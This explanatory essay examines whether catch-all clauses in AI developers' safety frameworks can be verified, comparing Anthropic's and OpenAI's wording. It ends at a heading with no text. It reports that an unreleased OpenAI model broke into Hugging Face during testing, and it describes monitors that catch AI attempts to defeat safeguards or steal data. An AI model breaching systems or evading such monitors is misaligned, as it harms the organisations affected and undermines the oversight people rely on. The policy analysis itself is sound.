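# Catch-all clauses in AI safety frameworks and whether they can be verified

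## What a catch-all clause is and what it takes to check one

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will find, judge and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. These are catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or AI systems escaping human control. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which they concede is somewhat arbitrary. Most developers list certain dangers in advance and state what they will do if a model poses one. Some add a catch-all clause, which is a general duty to act on any risk that appears unacceptable, whether or not it is on the list. The clause covers dangers that nobody thought to name, but outsiders have trouble telling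 whether the developer has honoured it.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary policies, and some now carry legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a rating exercise by the organisation SaferAI, reports that a breach can cost up to $1 million, but that what counts as a breach remains legally unclear. The uncertainty is greatest for the most vaguely worded clauses.

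### How a listed trigger works

A listed trigger is a condition, named in advance, that requires a stated response. In most frameworks, this condition is a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do that would make it dangerous. Developers test for the ability with evaluations and promise particular safeguards if they find it. For example, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first framework paired levels of capability with required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

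OpenAI's treatment of biological and chemical risks shows the steps. A model reaches the company's "High" threshold if it gives a novice enough help, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide, to create a known biological or chemical threat. Staff test the model and compile the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches a further threshold, "Critical", also needs safeguards during development.

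When OpenAI's models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, the company announced stronger safeguards, wider testing and extra security controls. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Both times, outsiders could look up the threshold and what the company had promised to do if a model reached it.

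Listed triggers still require judgement, and how much they fix in advance varies considerably. Someone has to decide what counts as "sufficiently minimized" and how much help is meaningful. METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, which leave less room for argument, while Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds because they adapt more easily to new models and contexts.

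### The six parts of a duty

A checker who wants to know whether a developer met a duty, listed or general, needs to find six things in it: who must act, what sets the duty off, what standard applies, what action follows, by when, and what record the decision leaves behind. Consider an invented catch-all clause:

*If we come to believe that one of our models poses an unacceptable risk, we will take appropriate measures.*

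The table sets it beside OpenAI's biology trigger.

| Part of the duty | OpenAI's High threshold for biology | The invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The Safety Advisory Group advises and company leadership decides | "We" |
| What sets it off | The model can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | The developer comes to believe that a risk is unacceptable |
| What standard applies | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | "Unacceptable" and "appropriate", both undefined |
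| What action follows | Safeguards, and no deployment without them | "Appropriate measures" |
| By when | Before deployment | No time given |
| What record remains | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | None |

The invented clause lacks a named person, a deadline and a record, all of which a competent drafter could quickly add. The trigger is harder to fix because the clause applies only once the developer forms a belief. If the managers never form that belief, the clause never requires them to do anything. OpenAI's threshold, by contrast, concerns the model, which someone else with access could also test.

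This makes it very hard for outsiders to tell why a developer has taken no action under the clause for a year. Perhaps none of its models posed an unacceptable risk, perhaps somebody saw one that did and kept quiet, or perhaps nobody looked. The last possibility is plausible. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether the developer commits to searching for previously unknown kinds of risk. Nine got zero and the other three got at most 10%. Those scores measure written commitments, and some companies may search more diligently than their documents suggest. But without a search, a catch-all clause covers only the dangers that people happen to notice.

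Most of the frameworks in the same study used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A developer that says it *may* act on unacceptable risk does not breach the clause by failing to act. Only a clause that says the developer *will* act can be a catch-all duty, so the question of checking compliance arises only for clauses worded that way.

### What an auditor can try to verify

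In an external review, a party the developer does not control examines its evidence or conduct. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish two kinds. A compliance review checks whether the company did what its framework requires. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough to contain the risk. For catch-all clauses, it helps to split compliance once more, so that an auditor has three things to verify: that the company made a decision, that it followed the process it had promised, and that its judgement was right.

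Board minutes or a signed statement from management are often enough to confirm that a decision took place. Homewood and colleagues class these as structural sources, which are easy to provide and carry little security risk. They also warn that such sources give limited assurance, because minutes seldom show how staff behave day to day.

To check the process, an auditor needs deeper access to the company, through approval emails, request tickets, staff interviews and walkthroughs of how work moves through it. The auditor also needs something definite to compare the evidence with. One method Homewood and colleagues describe is to translate each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that either exist or do not. In their mock example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe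 enough for a stated use. The objective has five controls, including two designated staff monitors and a quarterly review of the threat model, and the reviewer answers yes or no to each. A commitment like this, to take and record certain steps, is a process duty.

When a duty about process is precise, even a very small failure can be easy to detect. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that in October 2024 it reported finishing a round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ran out. Anyone could identify that breach by checking the dates, without any expertise. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, on the ground that haste lowers the quality of testing. The internal review that found the delay also found a less visible problem: some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic thought the resulting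 risk was low, but a reviewer would have to know a lot about testing language models to judge whether it was.

The remaining question is whether the judgement was right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates this from whether the company followed its procedures. The company commissions a third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and under certain conditions it must give an outside reviewer a nearly unredacted copy. That reviewer comments on the strength of the reasoning and states where they disagree with the key claims, but can find only that they would have reached a different conclusion. Such a disagreement may matter more for safety than a breach found in the compliance review, but it does not show that the company broke a promise.

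### Why judgement is where a catch-all clause fails

A catch-all clause can pass on decision and process if the drafter has filled in the missing parts. It usually fails on judgement, mainly because the auditor has no standard to compare the judgement with. An auditor with access to the model can check a capability threshold by rerunning the evaluation and comparing the result with the published description. But if the duty is to act on "unacceptable" risk, the auditor must first decide how much risk is acceptable, and the developer can always reply that it set a different limit. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, typically because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying what would count as either.

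Evidence is the other difficulty. A catch-all clause covers dangers that nobody foresaw, so nobody has designed tests for them. A listed trigger would have produced a table of results, but here the auditor may find a few worried messages and an argument between colleagues. Later events do not settle whether the developer complied, because a reckless release may turn out harmless and a careful decision may still precede a disaster. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers of such an open commitment may have to report that they cannot determine compliance. They also describe a worse outcome, in which the review becomes a box-ticking exercise and the reviewer certifies a promise so vague that almost any behaviour would satisfy it.

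An auditor can sometimes find a breach of even the invented clause. Suppose a company's own safety staff write that a risk is unacceptable, the executives agree in writing, and the company releases the model the next morning with no new safeguards. The company has then supplied the standard the clause lacks, and an auditor who can read those records can find the breach. Verifiability therefore depends on access. It is how reliably an outsider with stated access can tell whether a duty applied and whether the developer met it. A reviewer with the company's internal messages may be able to verify quite different things about the same clause than a newspaper reader can.

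Listed triggers also require judgement, though much less than catch-all clauses do. A developer can set a threshold too high, or declare a risk "sufficiently minimized" when it is not, and an auditor who checks only compliance will miss both.

### Detailed rules and broad standards

Lawyers have long argued over a version of this choice, between detailed rules that fix in advance what the law requires and broad standards that name a goal and leave its application to later judgement. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the 65-mile-per-hour speed limit as an example of a rule. A driver going 66 has broken it, whatever the circumstances. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions would be a standard.

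In the usual economic account, set out in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the content of a rule is decided before people act and the content of a standard is decided afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, while standards tend to take more work to interpret, both for a person deciding what to do and for an adjudicator judging the act later. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a command is as a separate matter from when the detail is supplied. An adjudicator can apply a standard in very fine detail, but that detail comes too late to guide the person who had to act.

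Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the distinction between principles and rules to the most advanced AI systems. Their example of a high-level principle is that such systems should be safe and secure, and their example of a specific rule is that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator does not yet know which behaviour would serve the goal. They stress that principles and rules lie on a spectrum, and that the right point on it can differ from one requirement to the next.

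A listed trigger is towards the rule end of this spectrum, and a catch-all clause is close to the standard end. The legal analogy fails, however, on who interprets the standard. When a legislature enacts a standard, a court or regulator eventually decides what it means. In a voluntary framework, the developer writes the standard and applies it to its own conduct, and nobody else decides what it means unless the developer has agreed to external review.

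### The GovAI grading rubric

The idea of scoring frameworks on qualities such as robustness comes largely from a rubric by Alaga and colleagues, written when only four companies had published a framework. Alaga and colleagues wanted governments, academics and civil society to be able to judge the frameworks, so that developers would not "grade their own homework". The rubric has seven criteria in three categories, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete.

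| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework, if followed, keep risks acceptable? | 3 |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it account for uncertainties? | 4 |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | 3 |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? | 4 |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people who implement it have the means to do so? | 2 |
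| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties scrutinise the framework? | 2 |

Graders mark the framework on each criterion from A, the "gold standard", to F, "substandard". The mark reflects how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort is proportionate to the stakes. Alaga and colleagues suggest that experts could grade by survey, in rounds of scoring and discussion, or as auditors with confidential access. They admit that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and they advise against a single overall grade.

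In the rubric, robustness is the extent to which a framework allows for changes in the risks and for failures in how the company assesses and reduces them. It has four indicators. Safety margins mean that the company acts before a threshold is reached, or more strongly than necessary. Redundancies are multiple, complementary methods for assessing and mitigating risk, so that one can fail without the others failing too. Stress testing means that the company tries to make its own framework fail, for instance by working through worst-case scenarios or inviting outsiders to challenge its assumptions. Revisions are regular reviews and updates as knowledge improves.

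Clarity is an indicator under transparency. Graders look for commitments written in understandable, concise, consistent and, above all, precise language that avoids ambiguous terms. The neighbouring indicator, comprehensiveness, is stricter. The description should be full enough for a third party to implement the framework independently, much as a scientist should be able to replicate an experiment from its published methods.

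Alaga and colleagues do not discuss catch-all clauses in the rubric, but applying their criteria to one can raise one grade and lower another. A sympathetic grader could credit the invented clause as a redundancy, since it gives the company a second route to action when the list of triggers has missed something. But the clause does badly on transparency. "Unacceptable" and "appropriate" are the kind of ambiguous terms the clarity indicator warns against, and two teams told to implement the clause independently would produce different procedures.

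The strength of the pull is debatable. A strict grader might refuse the credit for robustness, arguing that a bare promise is not a *method* of assessing anything. A company could also, in principle, earn a good robustness grade without a catch-all clause, through wide margins and frequent revision. The loss on transparency depends on how much the framework relies on the clause. One vague sentence added to a dozen precise triggers does little harm, but a framework that rests mainly on such a sentence gives an outsider very little to check.

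Verifiability is not one of the seven criteria, but it draws on two of them, transparency and external scrutiny, and a framework can do well on one and poorly on the other. A year later, Stelling and colleagues objected that high-level criteria such as robustness and clarity don't specify which practices would satisfy them. They used 65 narrower criteria instead, and scored discretionary wording lower than firm commitments. On some criteria they also gave credit for third-party audits, which can check what a company does even where its public promises are loose. They expected a framework that scored high on their criteria to do well on the broader rubrics too, but no framework has yet scored high enough to test this. The best of the twelve scored 34%, and the median was 18%.

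## Fallback duties as developers now word them

The companies that promised frameworks at the Seoul summit also agreed, under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below them. Four more companies have since joined the original signatories, according to METR.

Whether the Seoul promise works as a catch-all depends on how a company defines its thresholds. A threshold for a model's total risk would cover unlisted dangers, but most developers have written thresholds for specific capabilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and each of these covers only the capability it names. A company can therefore arguably keep the promise without having any duty to address a danger it never listed, unless its own framework has a fallback.

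### The commitment Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a catch-all commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing itself as a public promise that Anthropic will neither train nor deploy a model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" if its safeguards would not keep the risks below acceptable levels. The sentence does not mention any particular weapon or kind of misuse, so the commitment also applied to models that could cause a catastrophe in a way the company had never thought of.

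The sentence's standing within the policy was less clear. It appears in the executive summary, while the policy operated through capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. A sceptic could read it as a description of those thresholds and safeguards rather than a further duty. It also left "acceptable" undefined. Still, it restricted training as well as deployment.

Anthropic had by then made the listed part of the policy less rigid. In October 2024 it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. One reason, according to the changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that tests fixed beforehand might miss emerging risks. Anthropic kept the general commitment in that revision.

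Anthropic removed the clause in the next major version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It acknowledges this in the introduction. The earlier policy had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic no longer wanted to promise that because it feared that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

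The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve a set of existing protections, including classifiers that guard against dangerous use. It expects to meet the industry recommendation too, but says it cannot guarantee this.

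So the rewrite also weakened the promise on listed dangers, but there Anthropic at least replaced a commitment about the level of risk with commitments to particular measures. Unlisted dangers have no measures of their own, and the old sentence had been the main commitment covering them.

### "Would strongly consider pausing"

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for delays only in certain scenarios involving competitors and did not mention pausing in other circumstances. After readers raised this, Anthropic added a sentence about it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. According to the changelog, Anthropic "may consider pausing" even where the competitor scenarios do not apply. The company treats the addition as a clarification, and says on its policy updates page that it was already free under version 3.0 to pause in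 any circumstances it deemed appropriate, and still is.

The sentence in version 3.4 is a little stronger than either summary. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to improve the safety of its models, "even in cases not covered below". The changelog entries for versions 3.2 to 3.4 list no change to this sentence.

A company can pause its own projects with or without a policy, so stating that freedom adds nothing. The words "strongly consider" add something, because if a danger were obvious and the executives never discussed a pause, they would struggle to claim that they had strongly considered one. But if they discussed it for an hour and carried on, they would have fully complied. Even the invented clause, "we will take appropriate measures", committed the company to some action. Anthropic's sentence improves on that clause by naming the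 action, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to taking it, so it is a statement of intent and not a catch-all duty.

The sentence also lacks a trigger. "Cases not covered below" defines where it applies, but not how large a risk must be, or how strong the evidence, before a pause comes up for discussion.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, "we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). This is closer to a catch-all promise than anything the policy now contains for unlisted dangers, but it appears in parentheses in a personal essay and depends entirely on what the company believes.

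Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised a separate framework on the speed of AI development in its October roadmap. The company reasons there that policies aimed at stopping the deployment of dangerous models may also need to address how quickly research proceeds.

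### Duties that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, and one of these promises is broad enough to cover unlisted dangers. It applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. This promise covers catastrophic risk in general, but the argument is meant to be along the lines of the industry recommendations, which Anthropic has organised around listed threats.

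The conditions are narrow. "Highly capable" means a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. The duty also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether such a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

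Anthropic also makes a parallel promise for the opposite situation. If every competitor that has or is developing a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay until it does. If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay.

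Neither promise to delay covers the case that probably worries people most, a close race against a careless rival, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be safe. The company would then only have to strongly consider a pause. This gap follows from its reason for the rewrite, and Anthropic would presumably say that it is deliberate. The firm duties on unlisted dangers therefore apply when competition is weakest or when competitors are already behaving well.

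### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's firmest commitments are tied to its High and Critical thresholds, so a danger with no threshold triggers none of them. Even when a threshold applies, OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with a board committee overseeing the decision.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". One of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite, but OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework and gave no date.

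OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework, linking to the 2025 update, when it designated Astra the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, describes how the company manages risk, covering sandboxing, alignment tests and monitoring from training through to deployment, but it is not a new edition of the framework.

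For now, OpenAI's closest equivalent to a new fallback duty is a monitoring procedure it described in the August announcement. The procedure applies when the company evaluates its more capable models with tools, or trains them with tools through reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. Automated monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. When they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

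This procedure is much narrower than a catch-all clause. It covers only misbehaviour that the monitors can detect, and only inside OpenAI's own research operations, so it does not apply when a customer finds a new way to misuse a released model. But it does cover misbehaviour that nobody predicted. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so half an hour of doubt leads to a pause, whereas under Anthropic's sentence doubt leads to a discussion.

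In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply to every such run, whether or not a model had reached a threshold, so it would catch some dangers that the list misses. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It also says its guidelines are initial and expects them to change.

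### What counts as an unlisted danger

How much a fallback clause must cover depends on which risks the developer already lists, and the lists differ. OpenAI has a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is specific to cyberattacks. A model with exceptional hacking ability would therefore trigger a stated duty at OpenAI, but at Anthropic it might do so only indirectly, for instance by making sabotage by the model more plausible.

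*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* describes version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as having "tracked" and "critical" capability levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. These levels lead to risk assessments, safety cases and governance review. Misuse and misalignment are broad enough headings that most imaginable AI catastrophes would fit under one or the other. But the procedures depend on the levels, and an unforeseen kind of misuse may fit the heading without matching any level under it.

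Developers sometimes list a danger without testing for it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, since fast progress in any of them could threaten international security. For now the company evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to its models' strengths. A model that greatly sped up weapons research would match the threshold's description, but Anthropic does not test for that ability.

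Developers also set the outer limits of these duties differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and deals with statutory definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. It leaves some other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that the European Union's AI Act covers. That policy depends on legal thresholds for computing power. The Preparedness Framework does not, and may define catastrophic risk differently. An outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI owes any duty on an unfamiliar danger has to read both documents, and could find that the danger counts as catastrophic in only one.

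### The clauses side by side

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording with the six parts of a duty. The entries are ordered from most to least binding, starting with the commitment that Anthropic withdrew.

| Clause | Who must act | What sets it off | What standard applies | What action follows | By when | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (withdrawn) | The company | A model could cause catastrophic harm | Risks "below acceptable levels" | No training or deployment without safeguards | Before training or deployment | None stated |
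| Anthropic, version 3.4, when in the lead | "We" | A highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay "as needed" | Until the argument exists or the lead ends | None stated in the clause |
| OpenAI, monitoring procedure | Safety, security and research teams | An alert about a critical security boundary | Proof that the alarm was false | Pause the activity | 30 minutes | The alert |
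| Anthropic, version 3.4, other cases | "We" | Not stated | Not stated | "Strongly consider" a pause | Not stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | Not stated | Any frontier reinforcement learning run | Ideally, a safety case | Write safety documentation | Before the run continues | The documentation |

The order at the bottom of the ranking is debatable. Anthropic's sentence ranks slightly higher because it is about what Anthropic itself would do, whereas OpenAI's "should be required" expresses a belief about what ought to happen. But if both companies did as they wrote, OpenAI's would be far easier to check, because a reviewer could ask for the document that goes with each training run. To check Anthropic's, a reviewer would have to ask executives how strongly they had considered something.

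The same mismatch appears higher up. Anthropic's withdrawn commitment has the firmest wording in the table, but an auditor would have had to decide what "acceptable" meant before finding a breach. OpenAI's monitoring procedure has a named group of people, a deadline and a default action, so an auditor with access to the alerts could check whether the deadline was met. But the procedure comes from an announcement about current practice, which OpenAI can change more easily than a framework. Anthropic's lead clause falls between them. It says "will", but the company decides whether its model is highly capable, whether the evidence about rivals is clear and whether the argument is strong.

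### How a new danger gets onto the list

A developer can also deal with an unlisted danger by adding it to the list. This replaces general judgement with a listed trigger, provided that somebody is obliged to do it. Anthropic once had a modest obligation of this kind. From March 2025 it was committed to reconsidering its whole set of capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. It had promised only to review the thresholds, not to add any, but the review was tied to an identifiable event, so an outsider could have asked whether it took place.

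Version 3.4 has no equivalent. Anthropic expects its industry recommendations to "evolve significantly" and hopes they will become more specific. On automated research, it says adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible". Its Risk Reports must give its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so a reader can learn why a risk is missing, but the company does not have to add it. OpenAI is no more definite. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document", and the company said in August 2026 that the next version would better reflect the capabilities of future models.

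Developers can remove items from their lists as well as add them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company must publish the new text and record the differences, but may wait until the day the text takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026.

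In its July revision, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research is not met if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically while the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows. It argued, perhaps rightly, that in this case the trend might well continue rather than accelerate. But the same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so the promises to delay do not apply in that situation either, unless a model can replace the company's whole research staff. That leaves only Anthropic's statement that it would strongly consider a pause.

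## The case for relying on precise triggers

People who want a framework to rest on listed triggers usually accept that the list will miss something. They argue that a developer under commercial pressure can be relied on to keep only promises that others could catch it breaking, and that others could not catch it breaking a promise to act on "unacceptable" risk.

### The original if-then argument

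This reasoning shaped the first frameworks. In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its policy, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described what such a policy should contain. A developer should say which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections it needs, how it will test for early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how others can hold it to account. On accountability, METR wanted outside stakeholders to be able to "verify that this is happening (or notice if it isn't)".

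METR hoped that adopting a policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" of how the developer would behave, and a promise that nobody can check is a weak signal. METR did not claim, though, that a promise restrains a developer only if others can see it broken. It also thought precision would help developers themselves, by moving them "from broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". A security team that has only been told to be careful doesn't know what to build first, but it does if the company has promised to secure its models against theft before training one that could help with biological weapons.

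Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) makes the case at greater length. Karnofsky helped develop these ideas with METR and has since changed his view. An if-then commitment is a listed trigger with a promise to delay if the required safeguards are not ready.

In Karnofsky's main example, the "if" is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his notes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might be more than 10%. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot manage this should not deploy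 the model or even keep it. Karnofsky's follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

Precise triggers were attractive partly for political reasons. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can both sign an if-then commitment, because the second person expects it to require little beyond testing. They would find it much harder to agree on how to apply a catch-all clause, since they disagree about whether today's risks are acceptable.

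METR did allow one general judgement. A developer might in some scenarios continue past its own limits if it believed that the risks from its rivals' continued progress were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its work was no longer safe. Outsiders might dispute the judgement, but they would know that the developer had made it.

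### What the parties can see and what a court can verify

Economists who study contracts have a more formal version of the argument. They call a fact *observable* if the parties to a contract can see it, and *verifiable* if someone can also prove it in court. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) quotes an example from the economist Oliver Hart about one of his own books, for which his royalties depended on sales. Anybody can read the book and judge its quality, but if the publisher had promised royalties that rose with quality, neither side could easily have proved in a dispute that the book was good enough.

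The same reasoning applies to a safety framework. A duty puts pressure on a developer only if breaking it brings a penalty, such as a fine or a loss of trust. Whoever imposes the penalty must first establish that a breach took place, so an enforceable duty needs a trigger that outsiders can verify. A capability threshold serves the same purpose as the sales figures. It is an imperfect stand-in for danger, but outsiders can measure it. The catch-all clause presents a harder problem than Hart's book, because outsiders often cannot even observe the risk of an unreleased model.

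Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a coal mine that supplies a power plant at a cost of *c* to the mine's manager. The two sides would like a payment of *p* + (1 − *λ*)*c*, where *p* is a fixed sum and *λ* is between 0 and 1. After covering her costs, the manager keeps *p* − *λc*, so she gains *λ* dollars for every dollar she saves and has a reason to become more efficient. If a court can verify *c*, the parties can write the formula into the contract. If only the two of them can see *c*, the manager can exaggerate it, and the plant cannot prove that she did.

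Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole found a way round this. Suppose the manager reports a cost of 60 when the true figure is 40. The plant can challenge her by naming 40. She then pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer to supply coal at 50. If her cost were 60, she would refuse, because she would lose 10. Since it is 40, she accepts, which shows that she lied, and the plant receives the fine. If the plant challenges her wrongly, it pays a fine of the same size. Because the manager can foresee all this, she tells the truth from the start.

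So, in theory, parties can enforce a duty that depends on something only they can see. But Hart knows of no real contract that uses this method, and it requires an opponent who knows the true cost and can afford to bet on it. In an AI company, the people best placed to know are its own employees, who would risk their jobs by making such a bet.

Scott and Triantis call it "at best misleading" to conclude that people should avoid terms they cannot directly verify. Vague terms are common in business. Of 24,965 contracts in one database, 17% used "best efforts" and 53% used "reasonable". Scott and Triantis explain this by applying Kaplow's trade-off between drafting and interpretation to contracts, where nobody has to interpret a vague term unless a dispute reaches court. Even then the court does not have to investigate, because each side brings evidence and the judge need only decide which account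 is more likely. Thomas, in *Rational Contract Design*, objects that practising lawyers have barely heard of the trade-off, so drafters may weigh it less than the theory suggests when they choose vague terms.

A supporter of precise triggers can accept most of the defence of vague terms, because that defence depends on a court to interpret them, and a voluntary framework has no court. A developer that uses a vague term avoids the work of drafting a precise one, and nobody interprets the term later. The argument for precision is therefore strongest for purely voluntary frameworks and weakens as frameworks gain legal force.

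### Who decides, and when

Hart also asks who holds the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. He, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that governments' contracts with prison companies are detailed on food, hygiene, health care and education, but leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract. The three economists cite some evidence that private prisons are more violent.

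A catch-all clause lets the developer interpret its own rule when making what may be its most expensive decision. The company decides what "unacceptable" means after it has trained the model, spent the money and perhaps watched a competitor release something similar. Stopping costs the most at that point, and the people deciding would bear the cost. The word is loose enough that even a conscientious executive could be persuaded to continue. A threshold set two years earlier settles part of the question before anyone knows how much stopping would cost.

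Some current and former employees of AI companies share this worry. They warned of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" in an open letter quoted in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Those incentives affect precise triggers too. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments of any kind to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation stricter than anything developers would impose on themselves. A company can also rewrite an inconvenient threshold, but it has to change a published text, as Anthropic did five times in 2026, and readers can compare the versions. They have no such record if executives quietly change their minds about what is "unacceptable".

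Hart's coal mine example shows a limit of this argument. A power plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in advance. If ash turns out ten years later to be the one that matters, the mine may be entitled to supply high-ash coal. A list of AI dangers can fail in the same way. A clause requiring the coal to be "pure" helps only if someone other than the mine decides what "pure" means.

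### The fair-notice objection

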